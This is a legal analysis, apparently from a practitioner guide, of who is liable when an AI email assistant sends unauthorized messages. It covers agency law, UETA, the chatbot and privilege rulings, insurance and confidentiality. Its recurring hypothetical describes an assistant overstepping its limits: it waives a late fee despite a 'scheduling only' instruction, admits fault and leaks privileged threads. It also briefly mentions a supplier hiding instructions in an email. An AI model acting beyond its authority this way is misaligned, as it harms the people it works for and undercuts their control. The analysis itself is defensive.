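The secretary had no actual authority, because the company had privately told them to stick to scheduling, but the supplier could rely on apparent authority. The supplier never saw that instruction, and it had seen the company let the secretary answer from the general counsel's address, perhaps for years. The supplier's belief has to come from the company's conduct, so a secretary can't create apparent authority just by claiming to be authorized. Apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the secretary is authorized, even if the company privately narrows the secretary's job before then.

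The supplier's position is even stronger with the AI assistant, because the supplier believes the general counsel wrote the email herself, and she has authority to waive the charge. A footer reading "Automated scheduling assistant: cannot agree to changes to contracts" would weaken that belief considerably. The footer would help the company less if the company had honoured the assistant's last three concessions.

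A company can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the general counsel reads the email and tells the finance department to pay the supplier's invoice in full, she has probably ratified the waiver. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, so a clerk who pays the invoice without knowing about the email probably doesn't ratify the waiver.

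Even without authority or ratification, the company can be liable if it carelessly caused the supplier's belief and the supplier justifiably acted on it and was worse off as a result. The same applies if the company learns of the belief, knows that the supplier might act on it, and takes no reasonable steps to correct it.

### Why software is a tool in law

An AI assistant is not an agent in the legal sense, even if its maker calls it one, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook author on agency law, excludes machines and computer programs from this definition, even when they serve as intermediaries. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement's commentary, which calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". English lawyers tend to agree. According to Cripps' *Artificial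 Acceptance*, a user who deploys an AI system to accept contract terms will be bound by the terms it accepts.

Treating the assistant strictly as a tool is worse for the manufacturer than applying the law on secretaries. A company can argue that a secretary exceeded their authority, but nobody makes that argument about a tool such as a fax machine. The assistant's remit could then be irrelevant, and every message it sends would count as the company's own.

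*The Bot Gave Away the Store* instead applies apparent authority to customer-service chatbots, so the result depends on what the business led customers to believe the bot could do. This approach fits badly with the definition of an agent, but it is fairer when the outsider knows about the limits. The two approaches will often lead to the same result, because contract law also judges words by what a reasonable recipient would understand. Under either approach, a supplier who has read the footer could not reasonably understand the email as a waiver.

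The tool theory also leaves the company with nobody to hold responsible. A human agent has a duty to stay within their actual authority, so the manufacturer could dismiss the secretary or, in principle, claim the $60,000 from them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work for software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed. Desai and Riedl conclude from the same mismatch that developers should use agency law as a list of harms to prevent and build the limits into the software. For the late fee, that means blocking the assistant from answering suppliers about contracts, which is more useful than establishing afterwards what authority it had.

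### What the electronic-transactions statutes settle

Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law, settles one point in the supplier's favour by allowing a contract to form between a person and an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person's review. The official commentary rejects the argument that no contract exists because no human intended one at the time, since the intention comes from programming and using the machine. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA.

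The federal E-SIGN Act covers interstate and foreign commerce, including New York's. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract can't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision does not explain when an action is attributable, which is the main question when an assistant has ignored its instructions.

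Section 9 of UETA attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act, and the commentary includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The commentary's examples are a purchase order that the person types, one that an employee types with authority, and one that a computer issues because stock has fallen to a programmed level.

The manufacturer could argue that the last example doesn't fit. That computer did what its owner had programmed it to do, within set limits, while the assistant did something its owner had told it not to do. The employee in the second example also acted with authority.

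The supplier's reply is stronger. Under the commentary, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. The supplier also could not see the assistant's instructions, whereas the manufacturer chose the software, connected it to the general counsel's mailbox and let it send email. A court would probably attribute the email to the manufacturer.

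Even once the email is attributed, its legal effect under section 9 depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties. If the contract allows changes only in a signed document, the companies may argue about whether the email was signed. Under the commentary, a name at the end of an email counts as a signature if the sender intended to sign, but the general counsel set up her signature block years ago and never saw this message.

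Intention causes another problem, because courts traditionally define a waiver as intentionally giving up a known right. No one at the manufacturer intended to give up anything that day. Section 14 discusses intention in forming contracts, and it is arguable whether its answer also covers a waiver. Jones Walker summarises an argument by the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. On that reasoning, the manufacturer intended what its email plainly conveyed. The supplier can also avoid the problem by calling the exchange an agreed change to the contract, since it made a proposal and got the answer "Agreed".

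Under section 15 of UETA, an incoming message counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such mail, even if no individual knows about it. If the assistant files a supplier's formal notice under "Logistics", the notice still counts as received, and any time limit that depends on receipt may already be running.

### When the assistant's message is a mistake

UETA can release people from mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. If the supplier's clerk types 1,000 units to the assistant instead of 100, the clerk may be able to cancel if the assistant offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The clerk must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The companies can't waive this rule by contract.

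The manufacturer gets no matching right when its own assistant makes the mistake. Under the commentary, that is a system error, governed by the ordinary law of mistake unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Under that law, a company that alone made a mistake can sometimes avoid being bound if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The supplier had asked for exactly this concession, so a "yes" from the general counsel wouldn't look like an error unless, for example, she had refused the same request by phone an hour earlier. If the supplier had hidden an instruction to the assistant in its email, a court would be very unlikely to let the supplier keep the waiver.

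Singapore's highest court considered mistakes by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, automated trades went through at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them the next day. The court held that the reversal was a breach of contract. The majority judged whether the trader had known of a mistake by what its programmer knew when writing the trading software. That method suits programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. It would be much harder to apply if both sides used language models, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced the reply.

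### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

The best-known ruling about a company's chatbot is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within days, and Air Canada refused. The case involved neither a contract nor agency.

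Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone inaccurate information that they reasonably rely on to their detriment. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

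The decision carries less weight than its frequent citation suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts. An employee represented Air Canada, which relied on its contract terms without producing them. Moffatt was also a consumer, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A supplier with its own copy of the contract would find it harder to show that it reasonably relied on a one-line email.

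The legal basis also affects the amount. Suppose the supplier had planned to use air freight, which would have cut the delay to three working days, but cancelled it when it got the email. With air freight, it would have paid $33,000 in total, $15,000 for the freight and $18,000 in late charges. Without it, the late charges are $60,000. If the waiver is binding, the supplier owes none of that. If it has only a claim like Moffatt's, it can recover the $27,000 that relying on the email cost it.

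Some businesses honour such mistakes without disputing them. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted to customers, then kept testing the software to prevent more errors. When the sum is small and the customer is good, this is often cheaper than hiring a lawyer.

Two American rulings from the summer of 2026 also connect an AI agent's acts to the person using it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an AI browser that shopped on its site for users. A federal appeals court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under an anti-hacking statute. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says no appeals court had decided this question before. The ruling depended partly on the browser running on the user's own computer, and it did not decide who is bound by a purchase.

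Wu would decide liability by asking who the agent was acting for, regardless of where the software runs. Under that test, the manufacturer would probably be liable for the waived late fee, because the AI provider gained nothing from the waiver. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* (2026) suggests considering how specifically the person defined the goal, whether the system was built to produce the harmful result, and whether ordinary, foreseeable use led to that result. The general counsel's instruction was specific, which helps her company, but an unwanted concession is a foreseeable result of letting software answer suppliers. Both tests come from disputes over copyright and computer access, so a court deciding a contract case need not use either.

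In the other case, *Capconvert v. Brown*, a court had ordered a former employee and his new company not to use his old employer's information or AI tools built with it. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a magistrate judge found that they broke the order by leaving such AI agents running. The judge rejected the former employee's attempt to separate his own conduct from the agents'. Likewise, a company that discovers a waiver and leaves the assistant's settings unchanged will struggle to call the next waiver an accident.

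### How a prompt correction changes the outcome

Under American sales law, a company that has waived a term about future performance can usually take the waiver back by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so much that this would be unfair. The parts haven't arrived yet, so this rule could save the $60,000.

| When the company corrects the email | What has happened by then | Likely result |
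|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes later | The supplier has done nothing | The company has a good chance of keeping the charge |
| Two days later | The supplier has cancelled the air freight | The waiver probably stands, or the supplier can claim its $27,000 |
| Six weeks later | The general counsel knew about the email and had the invoice paid in full | The company has probably ratified the waiver |

The first result is likely but not certain. If a court treats "Agreed" as accepting a change to the contract, the manufacturer can't withdraw it just by giving notice. The manufacturer would have to show that the change was invalid, for example because the contract required a signed document. A correction also can't remove apparent authority that existed when the email was sent. But the correction prevents ratification, stops the supplier from relying on the email any further, and makes a court more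 willing to accept that the message was a mistake.

The general counsel should send the correction herself:

> At 9.04 this morning our scheduling software mistakenly sent you a message saying that we waive the late-delivery charge. Nobody here approved that message. We do not waive the charge.

A cautious lawyer would advise her not to add "Please tell us if you have already acted on it," because that invites the supplier to look for something it did in response to the email. She should also phone, since a correction helps only once the supplier knows about it. Recalling the original email isn't a safe substitute, because UETA treats an email as sent once it leaves the sender's control, and the commentary leaves open what happens if the sender later recalls it.

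Air Canada acknowledged its chatbot's "misleading words" only in February 2023, almost three months after Moffatt paid for the flights. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business owner who cancelled an order placed with an invalid AI-generated code, refunded the deposit and explained the problem. The customer's own behaviour made that case easier, but a customer who is refunded before delivery also has much less to claim.

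A company can correct an email within ten minutes only if someone sees it in that time. An assistant that sends without approval should therefore copy each outgoing message to a person who is at work. A daily summary at 6 p.m. is too late.

### The lawyer

The general counsel's client is her employer, which is more likely to reprimand or dismiss her than to sue her. An outside lawyer is at greater risk of being sued. If a law firm's assistant waives the charge on the manufacturer's behalf, the manufacturer can sue the firm for malpractice.

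The client has to prove that the firm was careless and that this cost the client money. Letting an assistant write to the other side about a client's rights without review would be strong evidence of carelessness, given what bar associations have published. Loss can be harder to prove, because the client must show that it would otherwise have collected the $60,000. If the contract excused the delay, or a court would have struck down the charge as a penalty, the waiver cost the client nothing. The firm may also be able to help the client avoid the loss, because in many states a lawyer needs the client's actual permission to settle a claim, so the client could argue that the email never bound it.

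A lawyer can be disciplined even if nobody suffers a loss. Under the ABA's model rule on supervising non-lawyers, a lawyer can be responsible for an assistant's conduct if the lawyer learns of it while the damage is still avoidable and does nothing reasonable about it. What the lawyer does in the ten minutes after the email can therefore affect their licence as well as the contract. An ABA opinion from 2018 also requires lawyers to tell a current client about a material error, so a firm can't keep such an error from its client in the hope that the supplier missed the message.

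A firm could owe duties to someone it never meant to represent, as in Oregon's example of the unrequested engagement letter. If that person misses a deadline because they thought they had a lawyer, they may sue the firm.

It is still unsettled who shares the blame with the lawyer. According to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), an ABA task force expects courts to work out case by case whether fault lies with the developer, the data provider or the lawyer who approved the work. A client will usually pursue the lawyer first, because the lawyer owed the client a duty and probably has insurance.

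### The executive

An executive who makes a contract for a company isn't normally a party to it, so the supplier couldn't ordinarily sue the general counsel or the chief executive for the $60,000. People who exceed their own powers are an exception. Suppose a purchasing manager may waive no more than $5,000, and the manager's assistant waives $60,000. If the company escapes liability because the supplier should have known about the limit, the supplier has little claim against anyone. If the company escapes liability for another reason, the supplier may argue that the manager implicitly promised that they had the authority, and is personally liable for the loss.

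The executive's duties to the company matter more. Executives are human agents, so under the Restatement they must stay within their actual authority and follow the company's lawful instructions. A sales director who switches on autonomous sending when the company allows only drafts breaches that duty, whatever the assistant then writes. The company can discipline the director, but it would probably still be liable to the supplier. Employers are responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including through careless use of software. A court could reach that result without treating the assistant as an employee.

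The assistant's records will often show who is at fault. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a ruling in which a court quoted a chief executive's chatbot conversations at length, compared the chatbot's suggested strategies with what the executive then did, and found that the company had broken its contract. In the late-fee dispute, a log containing the instruction "scheduling only, never discuss charges" would help the general counsel defend herself to her employer, but it would help less against the supplier, who never saw it. If the instruction were "just keep them happy", the log would weaken her position with both.

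### The AI provider

The manufacturer's claim against the provider depends first on their contract. Business software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accurate output and limit what the customer can recover. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance-industry report that standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the manufacturer pays $30 a month for each of 50 users, the cap is $18,000, less than a third of the late fee. The manufacturer would have to prove a breach of contract to recover even that amount.

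A large customer can try to negotiate a higher cap on the provider's liability for messages the assistant sends against an explicit setting. This is reasonable because the provider controls whether a "never send" setting works. Expecting the provider to pay is less reasonable when the customer has allowed sending and relied on a typed instruction such as "scheduling only", since providers warn that models can misread instructions.

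Product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, is a poor fit. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. They also generally reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, as with a waived fee, and leave those losses to contract law.

The provider can sometimes be an agent even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that "agent" in the discrimination statute has its ordinary common-law meaning. This could matter if an assistant rejects job applicants by email, but it does little to help a company that has lost a late fee.

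Several proposals would make developers pay more often. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would treat an AI system as a product. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines anyone who uses such a system commercially as a "deployer", which would include the manufacturer. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer might have to accept liability in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's reach, though it could then try to recover the developer's share. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability. The *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), a proposal from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would similarly void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

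The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As described, it might not help with the late fee, because the third party, the supplier, gained from the email and the developer's own customer lost. The act would better fit a case in which an assistant emailed the supplier's other customers a false accusation about the supplier. None of these proposals is law.

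### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts calls this ban "narrow but targeted", and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

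The law adds no new duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* notes that Californians were already responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care. Labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet opposed it.

The ban would matter most in a malpractice claim. A California firm whose assistant waived a client's right to $60,000 couldn't defend itself by arguing that the software acted on its own. It could argue that the client would never have collected the money, or that the provider shipped a broken setting and should bear part of the blame. If the firm sued the provider for causing the harm, the provider couldn't use the autonomy argument either.

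The ban matters less between the manufacturer and the supplier. It restricts defendants, and the manufacturer would be the plaintiff if it sued for the late fee. Even if the manufacturer were the defendant, its best argument would be that the supplier had reason to doubt the email. The statute does not bar that argument, because it concerns what the supplier knew.

### The insurer

Liability insurance pays claims that others bring against a company. The waived fee is the manufacturer's own lost income, so its liability policies would probably not cover it, even without an AI exclusion. Insurance becomes relevant if the supplier sues for its $27,000 or a law firm's client sues for $60,000.

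General liability policies mostly cover injury, damage to property and certain wrongs such as defamation. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in these policies from January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest one could refuse to cover a defamatory email that an assistant wrote. The exclusion would make little difference if the assistant made a bad concession, because these policies seldom covered that kind of loss.

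Professional liability policies, which pay malpractice claims, and directors' and officers' policies matter more for email. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for such policies, which would bar claims connected with almost any use of AI. Read literally, it could exclude a claim over a letter that a lawyer wrote and an assistant only proofread. Other insurers still cover AI mistakes like any other mistake, so two firms with the same assistant can have very different protection.

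An assistant can also jeopardize the company's existing insurance cover. Liability policies commonly forbid the insured to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent. When the sales director's assistant told Harlan Foods, "Sorry about this. We'll make it right," it may have given the insurer a reason to dispute the $180,000 claim. Many policies also require prompt notice of a claim, and an assistant that misfiles a demand letter can delay that notice.

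Before a company turns on autonomous sending, it should ask its broker in writing whether each of its insurance policies covers messages that no person approved. It should also check what it told the insurer in its application. If the form asked about AI and the company answered that a person reviews everything, the insurer may try to cancel the policy after the first claim.

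## What happens to confidentiality and privilege?

If an assistant reveals a company's settlement limit to an opposing lawyer, the disclosure can't be undone. When an assistant sends client information to the wrong person, the lawyer responsible for it has probably breached the duty of confidentiality immediately. Attorney-client privilege and work product protection often survive, provided that the company took sensible precautions and reacts quickly. Letting an AI provider's software read the mailbox probably doesn't end either protection if the contract requires the provider to keep the text confidential, but this is a prediction, because most of the rulings so far concern people who typed into chatbots.

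### What one email can break

The duty of confidentiality is the broadest of the three protections and covers even the fact that a client has a matter. White & Case's *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product* explains that disclosing privileged information to an outsider is enough to waive privilege, but a company waives work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will obtain it.

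Suppose an outside law firm is defending the manufacturer against Harlan Foods, the customer whose sealing units failed, and the firm's assistant sends one of these emails by mistake.

| Email | Confidentiality | Privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a recruiter: "She's in Columbus on Tuesday for the Harlan Foods mediation" | Breached | Safe, because the email reveals no legal advice | Safe |
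| To the manufacturer's advertising agency: the firm's memo on how strong the claim is | Breached | At risk, because the agency is an outsider | Probably safe, because the agency is not an adversary |
| To Harlan Foods' lawyer: the same memo | Breached | At risk | At risk |

The email to the recruiter does no damage in court, but the lawyer could still face discipline for it.

Client information can also be disclosed when every email goes to the right person. The AI provider receives any text its model processes, and an assistant can include facts from one client's matter in a letter about another's. Most of the case law concerns the provider's role.

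### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized material that included about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had typed in information from counsel, written the reports in order to talk to them, and later shared the results with them.

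Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. He found problems with each part of the test for privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on users' inputs and outputs and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
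- Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to consult Claude, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. The judge thought this point was perhaps closer than the others.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product argument failed because the lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

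Two side remarks in the opinion matter more for email than the main ruling. In one of them, a footnote, Judge Rakoff wrote that even if some of Heppner's inputs had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing them with Claude and Anthropic. A chief executive who pastes the general counsel's advice into a personal chatbot account runs the same risk.

The judge also wrote that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant who helped a law firm understand its client's affairs. Lawyers have based a lot of advice on this remark, even though the judge hedged it twice and didn't need it to decide the case.

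### Is a chatbot a third party or a tool?

On 10 February 2026, the day Judge Rakoff announced his ruling in court, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026), a federal judge in Michigan, reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case, and the defendants demanded everything about her use of AI. Patti denied the request. He found it late and barely relevant, and said work product protection would have covered the material anyway. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using ChatGPT had not waived that protection.

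The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Warner had no lawyer who could have directed her, and Patti ruled only on work product. He cited an earlier decision that voluntary disclosure to a third party waives privilege. His ruling is therefore little help to a general counsel who gives advice about an ordinary contract when nobody expects a lawsuit.

In March, in *Morgan v. V2X*, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) also protected a self-represented litigant's work with AI. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and its defendant had acted independently of his lawyer. Her reasoning is more useful for email than Patti's because she compared AI tools with hosted mail. She observed that Google has access to millions of people's messages, but Gmail users have not therefore given up all confidentiality.

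Courts have split over whether to protect AI material created by people who do have lawyers. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* describes a Massachusetts case, *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, in which a businessman received a letter about a possible default on a loan. He sent it to his romantic partner, who had ChatGPT draft a reply. The judge denied work product protection because the businessman had a lawyer but hadn't consulted one about the matter. The judge agreed that AI is "a tool not a person" but drew the opposite conclusion, that a tool's output does not reveal a lawyer's thinking.

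In June, a Texas court took a more protective view in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, holding that a company executive's ChatGPT conversations about his own case were work product. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge rejected the argument that a non-lawyer necessarily waives the protection by sharing information with ChatGPT.

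For civil cases, the Texas result seems better. The federal civil rule protects material that a party prepares for litigation, whether or not a lawyer asked for it, and Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) notes that *Heppner* departs from civil decisions that apply this wording. But a company can't count on that result, because these are all trial-court rulings. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* expects future opinions to examine details such as whether someone used a tool's default settings or a business version with confidentiality terms. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* also considers it unsettled whether AI is a "third party" or a "tool".

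Scholars disagree about this too. The Stanford Law Review article *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* discusses Elizabeth Guo's argument that a client who uses AI in confidence to prepare for a talk with a lawyer is using something like a notepad. On that view, it shouldn't matter whether the lawyer suggested using AI. Judge Rakoff responded to a similar comparison with online word processors by saying that using one doesn't make a document privileged either.

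### An assistant that can already see the whole mailbox

None of these cases involved an assistant connected to a mailbox. Heppner's exchanges with Claude were never privileged, but a general counsel's email to the chief executive about how to answer Harlan Foods is privileged before any software reads it. The issue is whether giving an assistant access to that email counts as disclosing it to an outsider.

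Using an AI assistant under a business contract probably doesn't waive privilege. The email is already on Microsoft's or Google's servers, and lawyers have long sent privileged mail that way. A provider that may not train on the text or pass it on is closer to a mail host than to the service Heppner used. According to National Law Review, *Heppner* depends on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of a lawyer's direction, so changing either fact changes the analysis. The main opposing argument is Judge Rakoff's footnote, which treats Anthropic like any other third party. A court that applied the footnote literally could find a waiver even under a business contract, though it would have to explain why hosted email is different.

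The case closest to a connected mailbox involves a protective order, a court order that limits what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who represented himself. The order required anyone who intended to "submit" confidential material to an AI tool to first certify certain safeguards in writing. Tillman kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own computer and let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open that folder when it worked on the case. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded."

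On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge held that giving the agent access to material counted as submitting it. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, told him to move it where his tools couldn't reach it, and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the motion. The ruling doesn't show that access alone waives privilege, because the judge was interpreting one clause and Tillman had conceded that the agent reviewed an expert report.

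Still, it should worry a general counsel whose assistant can read everything. If Harlan Foods emails its confidential machine drawings under an order with a similar clause, the manufacturer could breach that order as soon as the message arrives. The mail system should route such documents to a folder the assistant can't open, and the two sides should agree on a separate way to exchange them.

An executive's own questions to the assistant carry the most risk. An executive who asks it "Can we get out of paying Harlan?" is asking software for legal advice. That is close to what Heppner did, even if the company has a better contract with the provider. A written request from the general counsel would help, such as one asking the sales director to have the assistant collect every email about order 4471 so that the general counsel can assess the claim. A company-wide memo saying that the legal department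 approves of the software would help much less, because it doesn't direct anyone to use the software for legal work.

An assistant's handover note to in-house counsel has a fairly good claim to privilege, since its purpose is to get legal advice for the company. Copying the note to people who need it only for business reasons weakens the claim, and typing "Privileged" at the top does little to strengthen it.

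### What the provider's contract should contain

Dominguez Braswell wrote a clause for the *Morgan* case that also works as a checklist for a company's own mail. Under it, a party may put confidential material into an AI tool only if the contract:

- bars the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model;
- bars disclosure to anyone else, unless this is essential to the service and the recipient accepts equally strict duties;
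- lets the customer remove or delete the material on request.

The party must also keep written evidence of these terms. The judge accepted that this would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, at least for now.

Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* argues that its business terms meet the legal profession's needs. Anthropic has a stake in how the law is read, since it sells the product and its chatbot was the one in *Heppner*. It states that it does not train on business customers' content by default. It keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days where safety monitoring requires this, and a small group of staff may read content that its automated systems flag. A firm bound by a clause like the one in *Morgan* should ask how the 30-day retention fits with deletion on request. Tillman faced the same difficulty and told Airbnb that he couldn't certify what the provider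 did with its backups.

Anthropic also reads more into two of the cases than they contain. It suggests that *Heppner* left open the possibility of privilege when a lawyer directs the use of an "enterprise-level" AI, but Judge Rakoff mentioned only the lawyer's direction. It describes *Warner* as protecting disclosures to third parties that owe a duty of confidentiality, but Patti's order doesn't mention such a duty. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but a law firm should read the cases before citing them for it.

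### California's limit on sending client information

California lawyers must also follow a separate rule of conduct, whether or not privilege is lost. The State Bar of California says a lawyer must not set up an agent in a way that permits "autonomous external transmission of client information" without appropriate safeguards and human review. This includes automated emails, filings and data transfers.

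A lawyer's duty of confidentiality requires both safeguards and review, so a filter that blocks suspicious recipients isn't enough without human review. The duty also applies to how the lawyer configures the system, so a lawyer could fail to meet it before anything leaks.

For any email about a client, the safer reading is that a lawyer must approve each message, although a firm might argue that approving a template counts as reviewing every email that uses it. A lawyer who approves a template has reviewed only the wording, and the greater danger with confidential information is usually that the email goes to the wrong address.

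The State Bar probably doesn't mean "data transfers" to include the text that an assistant sends to its provider each time it reads an email. The term could literally cover that text, but no lawyer could review every such transfer. Elsewhere in the guidance, the State Bar addresses providers by telling lawyers to look beyond marketing assurances at how a product stores and shares information. If a tool poses material risks to confidentiality, lawyers need the client's informed consent before putting client information into it.

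### Facts from another matter

Suppose the law firm defending the manufacturer also defends a second maker of sealing units. A lawyer asks the assistant to draft the second client's settlement offer. The assistant searches the mailbox, finds the manufacturer's file and writes, "Comparable claims have recently settled for about two-thirds of the amount demanded."

Although the email goes to the right person and names nobody, so few companies make these units that the reader may work out whose settlement it was. The firm has also used one client's secrets in another client's negotiation. A check on the recipient's address would miss this, and the reviewing lawyer might miss it too, because they may not know where the figure came from.

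An unsent draft can also do harm. When a lawyer with a conflict of interest joins a firm, the firm often sets up a screen to keep the lawyer away from the files of a particular matter. An assistant that searches all the firm's mail could put information from those files into the screened lawyer's draft.

The State Bar of California tells lawyers to limit what an agent can access but leaves the method to them. The most dependable method is to give the assistant only the current matter's files for each task, because it then can't retrieve and repeat information from other matters. An instruction to keep matters apart works only if the model follows it every time.

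Keeping matters separate is easier in a document system with a folder for each matter than in a mailbox, where everything arrives together. A workable compromise is to let the assistant search all the mail when only the mailbox owner will see the answer, and to restrict it to one matter when it drafts for anyone else. The drafting should start in a new conversation, since the earlier search results would otherwise remain in the assistant's context.

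Companies need similar limits internally. If the assistant puts the general counsel's advice about a whistleblower into an email to the sales team, the email may expose the whistleblower. Passing legal advice to employees who don't need it can also weaken the company's claim that the advice was confidential.

### A privileged thread reaches opposing counsel

Suppose Harlan Foods has sued the manufacturer in federal court. At 5:20 p.m. on a Friday, the manufacturer's AI assistant answers a scheduling question from Harlan's lawyer and includes the wrong email thread. In that thread, the manufacturer's in-house counsel wrote, "We never tested these units at Harlan's speed. I'd pay up to $120,000 to settle."

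Under the ABA's model rule, a lawyer who receives such a message and should realise that it was a mistake must promptly notify the sender. The model rule doesn't require the lawyer to stop reading. California's version does, once the lawyer can tell that the message is privileged. The manufacturer shouldn't wait for the other side's good manners, and in-house counsel should write as soon as she knows:

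> At 5:20 p.m. today we mistakenly sent you an email thread that contains privileged legal advice. We do not waive privilege. Please stop reading it, delete every copy, including any that your client or your AI software holds, and confirm in writing when you have done so.

The words about AI software matter because Harlan's lawyer may have an AI assistant too. It could have summarised the thread within seconds, and deleting the email would not delete the summary.

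After such a notice about material that a party produced as evidence, the federal civil rules require the recipient to promptly return, set aside or destroy the material, retrieve any copies it has passed on, and not use the contents until the dispute over privilege is resolved. The recipient may also give the material to the judge under seal and ask for a decision.

Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) then determines whether the manufacturer has waived its protection. It has not, if it can show three things:

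1. **The disclosure was inadvertent.** Nobody at the manufacturer meant to send the thread, so this part should be easy, even though the software chose the text.
2. **The manufacturer took reasonable steps to prevent it.** The official note to the rule accepts that a party may meet this test by using advanced software to screen for privileged material. A block on unapproved email to opposing counsel would be good evidence. A company that let its assistant write freely to opposing counsel, with all its privileged mail within reach and only a typed instruction to be careful, would have a poor case.
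3. **It promptly took reasonable steps to fix the mistake.** A notice on Friday evening is prompt. If the manufacturer learns of the email in March, when Harlan's lawyer quotes it in a motion, it will have to explain why nobody was checking what the assistant sent.

Law360's *'Lessons Learned'* reports that a federal appeals judge doubted Uber's request to get back 42 documents it had produced by accident, and asked why this shouldn't be an example of "lessons learned". The judge was speaking at a hearing, not issuing a ruling, and Uber was a large company that had reviewed the documents more than once. A judge would probably react similarly if an assistant made the same mistake twice.

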